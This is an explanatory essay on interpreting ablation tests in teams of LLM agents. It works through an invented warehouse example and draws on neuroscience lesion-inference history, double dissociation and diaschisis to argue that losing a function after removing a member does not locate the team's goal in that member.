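# Does removing a member show where a group's goal resides? Lesion inference applied to teams of AI agents

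## What a removal test is and what it is asked to show

A removal test takes one part out of a working system and compares the system's behavior before and after. Engineers call this ablation, and neuroscientists speak of a lesion when the missing part is brain tissue. Developers now run the same test on teams of AI agents by deleting one member and giving the others the same tasks.

Investigators can use a removal test to look for where a team's goal resides. Suppose a team keeps reaching the same outcome and returns to it after disruptions. An investigator deletes the team's leader, finds that the team no longer recovers from disruptions, and concludes that the goal was in the leader. That conclusion is sometimes right, but it combines several claims, and the deletion provides evidence about only one of them.

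### Teams of agents and how they are wired

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as a system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a specified goal. The agents in this report run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text by predicting the next word, with software that lets the model use tools, keep records and exchange messages. Designers combine agents because a single agent performs poorly on long and varied work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the skills needed for such work conflict within one agent's instructions and limited working context. A team divides these skills among several roles, which it must then coordinate.

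Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other agents, passes messages and assembles the result. In the arrangement Reid and colleagues describe, the orchestrator receives the main task, while the other agents receive sub-tasks and generally do not see the whole. The orchestrator's authority varies a good deal between teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices a designer has to make: how to combine the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop.

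In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) added an orchestrator at the weak end of the range to a simulated supply chain. It sent selected information to the agents running the four stages of the chain and made no decisions. Even so, passing on the current week's customer demand cut total costs by about 18 percent for agents running on GPT-5 mini and by 38 percent for agents running on the older GPT-4o mini. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages between agents, from coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do. An orchestrator may supply either or both, and the label "orchestrator" doesn't specify which.

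Not every team has an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues compare four ways of connecting agents, and *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four in a study of how to measure each agent's contribution. The last column below shows Lu and colleagues' definitions applied to a team with four workers, counting a two-way connection as two links.

| Wiring | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches a result | Links with four workers |
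| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | Nobody | A program collects the separate outputs | 0 |
| Decentralized (peer-to-peer) | Every worker with every other worker | The workers share findings over several rounds | 12 |
| Centralized | Each worker with the orchestrator only | The orchestrator assigns, collects and synthesizes | 8 |
| Hybrid (mixed) | Each worker with the orchestrator and with the other workers | The orchestrator directs, and the workers also trade findings | 20 |

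The two studies differ in small ways. In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, the collecting program joins the outputs without comparing them, whereas in Lu and colleagues' it returns the first successful attempt. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams allow only limited traffic between workers. Taking out an orchestrator also takes out its links, which matters for a removal test. A centralized team of four workers drops from eight links to none, leaving the independent wiring, and a hybrid team of the same size drops from twenty to twelve, leaving the decentralized wiring.

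Rosters can also change while a team is running. *SwarmBench* describes a shift in the field from predefined roles toward orchestrators that create sub-agents as needed. A removal test is much easier to state for a team with fixed membership, so the next example uses one.

### A warehouse that stays at 50

Five agents run a small warehouse. One is an orchestrator and the other four are workers: one counts the stock each evening, one releases goods to customers, one orders from suppliers, and one books deliveries in. The wiring is centralized, so the workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. The stock stays close to 50 units. When a pallet falls and 20 units break, the stock climbs from 30 back to 50 within the week. When a supplier sends 20 units too many, the stock drops back to 50.

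The investigator now deletes the orchestrator and breaks another 20 units. This time the stock does not return to 50.

Keeping the stock at 50 is the team's *apparent goal*, meaning an outcome that a group keeps reaching or returning to, and that counts as a goal because treating it as one predicts what the group will do. The description must be one that could turn out to be wrong. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything can pass for an agent if its supposed goal values every outcome equally, and that such a description makes no real predictions. "This team keeps the stock at 50" implies larger orders after a breakage and smaller ones after a surplus, and a stock that settled at 65 would count against it.

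The word "apparent" leaves open what produces the behaviour. In some supply-chain simulations the answer is in plain sight. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a version of the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock from the next stage up. The players that the tested agent does not control follow a fixed ordering rule, and the rule contains an explicit target inventory along with a number that controls how fast orders correct the stock toward it. A simple warehouse rule of the same family would be:

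order = expected demand + α × (50 − current stock)

With α at one half and deliveries that arrive at once, a shortfall of 20 units shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. The 50 is easy to find in that rule, but it may not be in a team of language-model agents. It might be in the orchestrator's instructions, in those of the worker who orders, or in a spreadsheet that several members consult. The stock might even settle near 50 because of how the members respond to one another, with the number written nowhere.

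### Scoring persistence

Persistence is the tendency to return to the same outcome after a disturbance, and philosophers of biology have long treated it as a sign of goal-directed behaviour. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo that veers toward the noise of passing whales and then swings back toward its target ship. They pair persistence with plasticity, the ability to find the goal from different starting points. Neither sign is conclusive, since a ball in a bowl keeps rolling back to the bottom and few people would say it has a goal. Lee and McShea therefore present their measures as matters of degree and set no threshold for counting a system as goal-directed.

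For a group of agents, the persistence score is the share of disturbed trials in which the group returns to the outcome. To compute it for the warehouse, the investigator must first fix the disturbance (20 units vanish overnight), the tolerance (a stock between 47 and 53 counts as 50) and the time limit (ten days). Physicists who study how power grids and other networks recover from shocks use a closely related score called basin stability. *Recovery time after localized perturbations in complex dynamical networks* (2017) describes the usual way to estimate it, which is to start the system from many random states and calculate the fraction of runs that end up in the state of interest. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) defines a version of the score as the probability that the system has returned, by a chosen criterion, within a given time.

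One trial is weak evidence, because teams of language-model agents behave differently each time they run. Long and colleagues ran their supply chain 30 times for each of three models, keeping the environment and instructions fixed. With GPT-5 mini, the average total cost was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), another supply chain run by language-model agents, results varied enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model did better. For noisy systems like these, *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) treats each trial as a yes-or-no draw, in which the system is disturbed and either returns or does not, so the statistics of coin tosses apply. If the true persistence is 0.90, the standard error is nearly ten percentage points with ten trials and about five with forty.

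A persistence score also applies only to the kind of disturbance tested. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested single agents on tasks in which a software tool sometimes broke. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong, 49 percent when a tool failed once with a visible error, and 6 percent when a tool kept returning well-formed but false data. Both kinds of fault can occur in the warehouse. A broken pallet shows up in the evening count, but if a faulty scanner keeps reporting 50 when the shelves hold 30, the team sees no error to correct. Zhu and colleagues also calculate their recovery rate only over trials in which the agent encountered the fault, so an agent gets no credit for recovering from a fault that never reached it. A persistence score likewise needs to count only trials in which the disturbance reached the team.

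A removal test also needs an undisturbed group for comparison, because without one an investigator cannot tell a failure to recover from ordinary drift. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) builds this comparison into its measure. The researchers had groups of people and groups of language-model agents harvest apples from a shared orchard, removed some of the apples partway through, and scored each group so that 1 means it did as well as an undisturbed baseline. Because the groups behaved differently even when left alone, the researchers used one common baseline to rank them. A removal test has the narrower aim of showing how a disturbance affects one particular team, so the team with its orchestrator and the team without it each need their own undisturbed trials.

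Here are invented results for the warehouse. Each cell gives the number of trials, out of forty starting at 50 units, in which the stock was between 47 and 53 on day ten.

| | 20 units removed | Left alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team with orchestrator | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 38 of 40 (0.95) |
| Team without orchestrator | 4 of 40 (0.10) | 12 of 40 (0.30) |

The full team's persistence is 0.90. Since it reaches the band only 95 percent of the time when nobody interferes, the breakage has very little effect. Deleting the orchestrator lowers persistence to 0.10. The right-hand column shows that the smaller team mostly fails to stay at 50 even when nothing breaks, so it has lost the ability to hold the level as well as to return to it. The persistence scores alone would not show this.

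Some returns happen by luck. Lee and McShea correct for this with the formula

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves an entity makes, G is how many of them go toward the goal, and R is the share that would go toward it if the entity moved at random. A score of 1 means every move goes the right way and 0 means no better than chance. On this scale the bacterium *E. coli*, swimming up a chemical gradient, scored only about 0.04 over most of its course, which works out at 52 moves in every hundred toward the attractant. The same correction carries over from moves to trials. Suppose a warehouse that places random orders ends up between 47 and 53 in a tenth of its trials. The full team's corrected persistence is then (0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.89, and the team without an orchestrator scores zero.

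### Three claims about the orchestrator

The persistence is gone, so the investigator says that the goal was in the orchestrator. This could be a claim of *necessity*, that the team needs the orchestrator to keep returning to 50. It could be a claim of *content*, that the orchestrator holds the target or sets it for everyone else. Or it could be a claim of *ascription*, that the orchestrator is the best candidate among everything in the warehouse that might be said to have the goal. Each claim needs its own evidence.

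Whether the orchestrator is necessary depends on how much the team's persistence differs with and without it, when everything else is kept as similar as possible. Deletion measures this difference. Lu and colleagues call this a leave-one-out comparison, in which the investigator changes one agent, leaves the others as they were, and subtracts the team's old average score from the new one. For the warehouse, that gives 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80.

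A removal test shows only how a member affects the score being used. Lu and colleagues found that agents that improved a medical team's diagnostic accuracy could worsen its ethics scores, so no single ranking of the agents' importance would have been right for both. Most removal tests on agent teams score the quality of the work. In a typical example, *PublicAgent* (2025) removed specialists from a data-analysis team one at a time, let the orchestrator fill the gap, and had judges compare the resulting reports with those of the full team. Without the analysis agent, the team lost between 76 and 100 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model. That is good evidence that the team needs an analysis agent to write good reports. The warehouse test instead scores persistence at 50 and removes the orchestrator.

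Content is a claim about what the orchestrator contributes while it is present. To show that it *holds* the target, an investigator would look in its instructions, its memory or its model's internal activity for something that represents 50 and guides what it does. Looking inside a model is hard but feasible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a study of an agent, running on GPT-OSS-20B, that had to navigate a grid to a goal square. The researchers first checked that its behaviour was sensitive to task difficulty and steady under irrelevant changes. They then probed the model's internal states and found information about the locations of the agent and the goal. To show that the orchestrator *sets* the target, an investigator would change its target to 70 and see whether the stock follows. Deletion can show neither,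 because a deleted orchestrator has no target to read or change.

Two versions of the warehouse show how these claims differ. In the first, the orchestrator's instructions contain the number 50, and each morning it tells the ordering worker how much to buy. In the second, the ordering worker's instructions contain the number, and the orchestrator only forwards the evening count. Removing the orchestrator from either version stops the stock from returning to 50. The necessity claim is therefore true of both versions, but the content claim is true only of the first, even though the table of results could look the same for both.

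Ascription is harder to pin down because it compares descriptions that assign the goal to different candidates, such as the orchestrator, the ordering worker or the team as a whole. Jørgensen and colleagues, whose formal account of collective agency uses causal models, propose to treat a group as an agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, likewise want empirical tests to decide when to call a system goal-directed, whatever the system is made of. In the warehouse, the rival descriptions can be used to predict what will happen under disturbances that nobody has tried yet. Suppose the usual supplier closes. If the goal belongs to the orchestrator, its instructions to the workers should change in ways that would bring the stock back. If it belongs to the team, the stock should come back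 by one route or another, perhaps with little change in the orchestrator's messages. The description that predicts better over many such cases is better supported. All of this evidence comes from the team of five, whereas deletion produces a team of four, and a description that fits the four poorly may still fit the five very well.

*Lesion inference* is reasoning from what disappears when a part is damaged to what that part does. Neuroscientists have practised it since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked specific impairments to local brain injuries. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) gives the case of the patient H.M., who had severe difficulty forming new memories after surgeons removed tissue from the medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial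 role in acquiring memories. Lesions were long considered the gold standard for showing that a function needs a given region. Researchers have since tried the same reasoning on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understood.

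## Why a function lost on removal need not lie in the part removed

By the 1870s physicians agreed that damage to one half of the brain, usually the left, could leave a person unable to speak. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson accepted this, but argued in *On the Nature of the Duality of the Brain* (1874) that "to locate the damage which destroys speech and to locate speech are two different ..." He thought the damage usually lay toward the back of one fold in the left frontal lobe, but he would not place speech there.

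A patient of Jackson's who could not say "gold is yellow", aloud or to himself, readily understood the sentence when someone else said it, and might still swear when annoyed. Jackson concluded that such a patient could no longer form statements but still had words, which the undamaged right half of the brain also handled. A physician who reported that the injury had destroyed "language" would have described the loss wrongly before asking where language was located. The warehouse investigator can make the same mistake. If the stock stays at 30 after a breakage, the team may have lost its target, but it may instead have lost the evening count or the means of placing an order.

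### Three games on one chip

Lesion inference is hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They modeled the study on *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. Lazebnik suggested that biologists faced with a radio would collect many identical ones, fire metal particles at them from close range, and note which broken component went with which fault. Jonas and Kording wanted a device that was more complicated than a radio but just as well understood.

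An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The map was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

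| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors | Share of the chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two of the games fail | 200 | 6% |
| One of the games fails | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Disabling a transistor in the last row stops *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games. Lesion inference would make it the Donkey Kong transistor, a reading that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program may use. A game fails when its opening moments happen to need an operation that the disabled transistor supports, so the label would depend on which games were tested. Jonas and Kording left out a fourth game, *Asteroids*, because it did not reliably produce images. Had it worked,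 some of the transistors that stop only *Donkey Kong* might have stopped *Asteroids* as well.

A more basic problem with the Donkey Kong transistor is that *Donkey Kong* differs from *Space Invaders* only in its program. Players plugged that program into the console on a cartridge, and Jonas and Kording loaded it from a separate file. The chip was the same for all three games. Since the experiment damaged only the chip, no result could have pointed to the program. A removal test can only rank the parts that someone removes. If the number 50 is in a spreadsheet that several warehouse agents consult, an investigator who deletes the five agents one at a time will probably find an agent whose absence stops the recovery, but will not find the spreadsheet.

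The 1,560 transistors whose removal stops every game more closely resemble an orchestrator. An experimenter who tested only *Donkey Kong* would have found at least that many transistors that the game needs to start, with no sign that most of them matter just as much to any other program. The warehouse investigator is in the same position, having scored only one outcome.

Jonas and Kording also recorded from the transistors without disabling any. They found a few whose switching rate varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct part in setting brightness. So finding activity inside an orchestrator's model that tracks the stock level does not by itself show that this activity controls anything.

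### Specific losses

Scoring more than one task would improve the test. Neuropsychologists call it a *single dissociation* when damage to one part disrupts function A and spares function B. Suppose the warehouse without its orchestrator stops returning its stock to 50 but still books every delivery correctly. The team still functions, so the loss begins to look specific to the stock target.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber objected that one task may just be easier to disrupt than the other, as Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Teuber was drawing on Karl Lashley's experiments with rats. Destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, wherever the damage fell, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but its habit of running a simpler maze survived damage to as much as 50 percent. This difference doesn't require a special region for complex mazes.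 In the warehouse, holding the stock at 50 takes several agents acting in the right order, while booking in a delivery takes one agent and a ledger, so almost any serious damage would disrupt the first before the second.

Teuber's remedy was the *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part disrupts A and spares B, and damage to a different part disrupts B and spares A. To get one in the warehouse, the investigator deletes the booking agent from a second copy of the team. Deliveries now go unrecorded, but the evening count still gives the true stock, and the level still returns to 50. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Teuber thought conclusive proof required a pattern like this.

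In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater replies with an example from digestion. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. One digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, and damage to those differences is enough to produce a double dissociation as extreme as one likes. Someone who knew no anatomy might infer two digestive systems from these cases. A double dissociation does not even require each task to have a component of its own. Chater imagines a javelin thrower and a shot-putter who have each blistered a hand from too much practice. Each can manage only the other's event, because the javelin and the shot press on different parts of the hand, although both events use the whole body.

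Removing one transistor from the 6502 stops only *Donkey Kong*, and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*. This is a double dissociation by Teuber's definition, even though both games run on one set of circuits. Simulated neural networks can produce the pattern too. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, describe models in which a single integrated network processes two categories of word. The categories also differ in some other way (concrete words may have more features of meaning than abstract ones), so each comes to rely more on a different part of the network, and damage to those parts affects the categories unequally.

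Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) tested these inferences more directly in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*. They simulated damage to the network that connects the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, with the cortex, and tracked the resulting fall in activity elsewhere. They then applied each kind of inference that researchers had used to assign functions to brain structures. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong place.

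A second brain injury sometimes restores a function lost to the first. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe one case, the Sprague effect. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the other side partly restores it. If the ability had been in the lost cortex, removing more tissue could hardly have brought it back. Enough of the tissue needed for vision must have survived the first injury, and something else in the brain must have kept it from working.

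Davies defends double dissociation against some of its critics by arguing that it supports a claim about separate systems when that claim is the best available explanation of the pattern. It need not entail the claim, he points out, because no evidence in any science logically entails the theory that explains it. This seems right, and it means that the claim has to be compared with rival explanations. In the warehouse, an orchestrator that only forwards the evening count would produce the same double dissociation as one that holds the target, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

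### Damage that comes in bundles

Strokes also make it hard to tell which damaged part caused a symptom, because a blocked artery harms the whole area it supplies. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, distinguish the critical part of a lesion, which causes the symptom, from incidental parts that tend to be damaged at the same time. Data from a single patient cannot show which part is critical, and even data from a large group may be misleading if the two parts are nearly always damaged together.

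*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this leads to wrong answers. The researchers took real damage maps from 581 stroke patients, divided each brain into 41 areas, and made up the symptoms. In the simplest version, they chose one area as the source of an imaginary ability. Patients whose damage to that area passed a threshold scored 0, and everyone else scored 1. They repeated this for each area and tested whether standard methods could find the source.

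Two of the methods examine one area at a time. One correlates the amount of damage in an area with the patients' scores, and the other compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. Both found the one true source every time, but they also flagged many uninvolved areas. Of the forty uninvolved areas in each simulation, the correlation method correctly ruled out only 31 percent and the comparison method 47 percent, leaving about 28 and 21 false locations. These clustered in the same arterial territory as the source. Correcting the comparison method for the overall size of each patient's lesion raised its figure to 70 percent, which still left about twelve false locations.

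Methods that consider all 41 areas jointly did much better. Two of them made no errors in this simplest version, and they correctly ruled out 98 percent of the uninvolved areas after the researchers added random noise to the scores. When two areas contributed to the ability by degrees, either working together or partly standing in for each other, the joint methods ruled out only 50 to 62 percent of the uninvolved areas.

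Deleting an orchestrator removes several things at once, even though the investigator chooses exactly which agent to delete, with more control than a stroke allows. The team loses the orchestrator's instructions, its memory of earlier days, the workers' routes for exchanging messages, and whatever the orchestrator did to keep their actions in order. If every trial removes all of these together, more trials will not show which were critical and which were incidental, just as more patients with identical strokes would not show which of the damaged brain areas mattered.

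A simulated rescue team shows how much one simple item in such a bundle can matter. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o mini agents move around a two-dimensional map. In the test mission, they have 2,000 time steps to look for 35 victims and carry them to a hospital one at a time. An event scheduler, a piece of ordinary software, orders the agents' actions by time so that several agents can act in parallel. The researchers disabled one component at a time and ran each version three times on the easiest map.

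| Component disabled | Victims rescued, on average | Steps taken, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 | 731 |
| Messages between agents | 35 | 718 |
| Agents' memory | 35 | 1,062 |
| Event scheduler (agents take turns instead) | 20.67 | Over the limit |
| Navigation directions | 14 | Over the limit |

The team's goal of rescuing victims came from the mission description. If we used the table to locate that goal, the navigation directions would be the first candidate and the scheduler the second, but neither is plausible. The scheduler runs whichever action is due next, whatever its purpose, and would work equally well for a team with a different goal.

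Without the scheduler, the agents had covered about 61 percent of the map when time ran out, so the team may have been slow but still fully committed to the rescue. Likewise, the warehouse test ends after ten days, so a team that needs fifteen would score the same as one with no target. Many orchestrators do some scheduling, so deleting one can cause this kind of slowdown, among other effects.

### How far a loss should move the odds

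A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence can be. Take two hypotheses about the warehouse. On the first, the orchestrator holds the target. On the second, it is a *relay*, a member that the others need in order to communicate or act but that does not set what the group aims at. Suppose that deleting the orchestrator would stop the recovery with probability 0.95 if it holds the target, allowing a small chance that the workers manage without it. Suppose the probability is 0.90 if the orchestrator is a relay, since deleting it cuts every link in a centralized team. Before the test the investigator thinks the hypotheses equally likely. The recovery stops, and Bayes' rule gives

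P(holds the target | loss) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The loss was almost certain under either hypothesis, so observing it raises the investigator's confidence only from 50 percent to 51 percent.

The second probability, that the loss would occur even if the orchestrator were only a relay, limits the test. The next table varies it while keeping the first at 0.95 and starting from even odds each time.

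| Probability of loss if the orchestrator is a relay | Probability that it holds the target, after a loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 51% |
| 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 90% |

A loss of function is persuasive evidence that the goal resides in a member only if the same test would usually cause no loss when the member merely relays messages. Deleting a member from a centralized team is close to the worst test, because losing a relay would usually disrupt the team too.

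Repeating the deletion does not solve this problem. Multiplying the evidence from ten deletions would raise the probability to about 63 percent, but this assumes that the trials are independent under both hypotheses. If the orchestrator is a relay that the workers cannot do without, every deletion will produce the same loss. Ten losses in a row firmly establish that the team needs its orchestrator, but they provide almost no further evidence about where the target resides.

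The opposite result, in which the team kept returning to 50 without its orchestrator, would be stronger evidence. On the same figures, the probability that the orchestrator held the target would fall from 50 to 33 percent, because this result has a probability of 0.05 if the orchestrator held the target and 0.10 if it did not. Other members might have covered for the missing orchestrator, so the 0.05 needs some thought before anyone relies on it.

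Seghier and Price recommend stating lesion results in terms of probability, so that damage to a region matters if it makes the symptom more likely. That is a sensible standard for the necessity claim. The content claim requires comparing how likely the loss is under each account of what the member contributed. Those likelihoods can be nearly equal even when the evidence of necessity is overwhelming.

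### Control removals

An investigator can replace the guess of 0.90 in that calculation with a measurement. In a *control removal*, the investigator removes something known to hold no goal and records how much persistence falls. If it falls as much as it did when the orchestrator was removed, a fall of that size is not evidence that the removed part held a goal.

For the warehouse, the investigator could build a second team in which a simple program replaces the orchestrator. The program only forwards messages and has no instructions about stock, and the ordering agent's instructions contain the 50. Suppose this team returns to 50 in 36 of 40 disturbed trials, like the original, but in only 5 of 40 after the investigator deletes the forwarding program. (These numbers are invented.) Its persistence has fallen by 0.775, compared with 0.80 in the original team. The standard error on the difference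 between the two falls is about 0.10, so the test shows no detectable difference between them. Deleting the hub of this team lowers persistence by about 0.8 whether or not the hub holds a target. The orchestrator may still hold one, but the deletion is not evidence that it does.

A control removal should also be about as disruptive as the removal it is there to check. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, worked out a way of arranging this inside neural networks that classify images. These networks consist of a series of blocks, and researchers commonly "remove" a block by replacing its output with its average output. Doing so changes the signal passing through the network by a certain amount at a certain place, and perhaps any change of that size at that place would do harm. Kousar and Zia therefore paired each removal with a control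 that made the same change with its components shuffled. The shuffled change had the same size and entered at the same place, but it no longer had anything to do with what the block had computed. They defined the content effect of a block as

content effect = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real removal

A positive value means that losing the block's own work did extra harm.

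Kousar and Zia ran the comparison on 50,000 images. In the smallest version of a network called MambaVision, the content effect averaged over all the blocks lay between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points, so the shuffled changes did practically the same damage as the real removals. In another network, DeiT-Small, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls, which shows that the method can detect lost content. Part of the contrast arises because removing a single MambaVision block does little damage, on average between 0.11 and 0.34 points depending on the size of the network, which leaves little room for a content effect. As a share of the damage to accuracy, MambaVision's content effect was similar to that of a third network, Swin-T, and far below DeiT-Small's.

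The MambaVision network has two types of block, and within each stage one type always comes before the other. The later positions were several times more sensitive to a change of a given size, so someone who compared the two types by removal alone could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of type. In a centralized agent team, the orchestrator is always at the hub, so an effect of its position could likewise be mistaken for an effect of its role.

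The number of links is one rough measure of size. In the centralized warehouse, the orchestrator has eight links and each worker has two, so a worker is a poor control. The full hybrid wiring allows a fairer comparison because every member exchanges messages with the other four and so has eight links. There, an investigator could delete a worker whose instructions do not mention the stock target and see whether deleting the orchestrator does more harm.

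The investigator could also match the volume of messages by replacing the orchestrator's messages with ones from randomly chosen other days, keeping their usual length and time. Kousar and Zia ran a comparable check by replacing a block's output with the output it had produced for a different image. In a team, however, an order based on last Tuesday's count may mislead the workers more than no order would, and an old message may still contain the number 50. This control is better suited to testing whether the team needs up-to-date messages than to finding the target.

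If removing the orchestrator impairs the team clearly more than a matched control does, something about the orchestrator beyond its position matters to the team. That might be the target, or it might be skill at forecasting demand, which would help bring the stock back to 50 but is not itself a goal.

### When removals are informative

Agents can hold goals and transistors cannot, so an orchestrator with written instructions is a better candidate for holding a target than a transistor is. This raises an investigator's starting confidence but does not make deletion a stronger test. If reading the instructions has already made the investigator 80 percent confident that the orchestrator holds the target of 50, the deletion raises that confidence only to about 81 percent. A program with no goals could also do much of an orchestrator's work, such as forwarding and scheduling.

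In some animals, removing a single cell is revealing. Jonas and Kording mention individual neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the H1 neuron in the fly, whose loss can change behaviour markedly, though they add that knowing where a function sits is only a first step toward understanding it. After the failures in their large simulated network, Young and colleagues turned to a simple network that reproduces how an animal orients itself, including after damage. Working from its known connections and a precise definition of function, they could use lesions to recover reliable, detailed information about which structures contributed to what. A team of five agents with a complete message log is much more like that simple network than like a human brain, so deletions should be more useful in the team than in a brain, provided the investigator uses the wiring and the log to interpret them.

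Jonas and Kording also concede that they would have learned more from lesions if they had been able to isolate a single function, for instance by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. Starting up a video game involves many operations at once, and the failure of any one of them looks the same on the screen. Researchers can seldom get a brain to do only one thing, but can do so fairly easily with a team of agents. The investigator could reduce the warehouse task to a single decision, in which the team sees a count of 30 and has to choose an order, with no customers to serve and no deliveries to book. If deleting the orchestrator spoils even that decision, there are far fewer possible explanations than after a failed ten-day run.

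## Checking whether the removal disabled the members left behind

In 1861 the American physician John Call Dalton described pigeons with damage to the cerebellum, a brain structure that helps coordinate movement. The birds were very clumsy at first but later recovered well. Finger, Koehler and Jagella (2004), in *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*, recount the two explanations Dalton considered. The rest of the cerebellum might have taken over the work of the damaged part, or it might have been able to coordinate movement all along, but the injury had temporarily disabled it.

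If the second explanation is right, anyone who tested the pigeons on the first day would have credited the missing tissue with an ability that the remaining tissue had. The warehouse investigator could make the same mistake. The four workers may have everything they need to bring the stock back to 50, including the number itself, and still fail because removing the orchestrator has left them unable to work.

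### Diaschisis

In 1902, the Zurich neurologist Constantin von Monakow gave the name *diaschisis* to the loss of function in an intact part because a connected part was damaged. Carrera and Tononi's "Diaschisis" (2014) lists four elements in his fullest definition, from 1914: a local injury, a loss of excitability somewhere else, an interruption of the connections between the two places, and a gradual fading of the effect. The distant tissue is undamaged, but it stops responding normally because it has lost input it used to receive. Von Monakow distinguished this from swelling, pressure and poor circulation, which also follow brain injuries but have less specific effects.

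Von Monakow used diaschisis to explain why sudden damage to the right half of the brain sometimes disturbs speech for a while in right-handed people, whose speech usually depends on the left half. On his account, the injury cuts off input to the matching area on the left, which stops working and then recovers. Diaschisis typically fades within hours or days, according to Finger and colleagues, and von Monakow thought that it wore off passively, without any other area taking on a new function. Like Hughlings Jackson, he held that locating a symptom does not locate a function. He thought that only the symptoms that remained after diaschisis had passed could reveal anything about location, if lesions could reveal it at all. Even those symptoms called for caution, because the distant areas were still missing some of their inputs.

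Brain scanners have shown these remote effects since the late 1970s. The best-studied case is crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which damage to one side of the cerebrum lowers energy use and blood flow in the opposite half of the cerebellum. Researchers disagree about how much this matters to patients. Carrera and Tononi found no definite effect on behaviour, but Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, cite work linking its persistence to poorer outcomes after a stroke. The evidence is clearer for damage deep in the brain. One patient with a stroke in the left anterior thalamus had severe memory loss, and scans showed reduced energy use in the posterior cingulate cortex, an undamaged region that receives signals from the anterior thalamus.

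Diaschisis does not always pass. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes SM, a 47-year-old man who injured his head in a car accident at 18. His lesion, on the right side, is about one cubic centimetre, yet he recognizes objects so poorly that damage on both sides at first seemed likely. He named 61 percent of intact pictures, compared with 97 percent for people without brain damage. The matching region on his left side is structurally intact but responds abnormally to the shapes of objects. In an earlier scanning study, that region seemed normal when SM just looked at objects and became clearly abnormal only when he had to tell them apart, so an easy test can miss a remote effect.

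### Silencing an area and destroying it

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared the effects of temporarily silencing a brain area with those of destroying it. Surprisingly, the temporary silencing did more harm.

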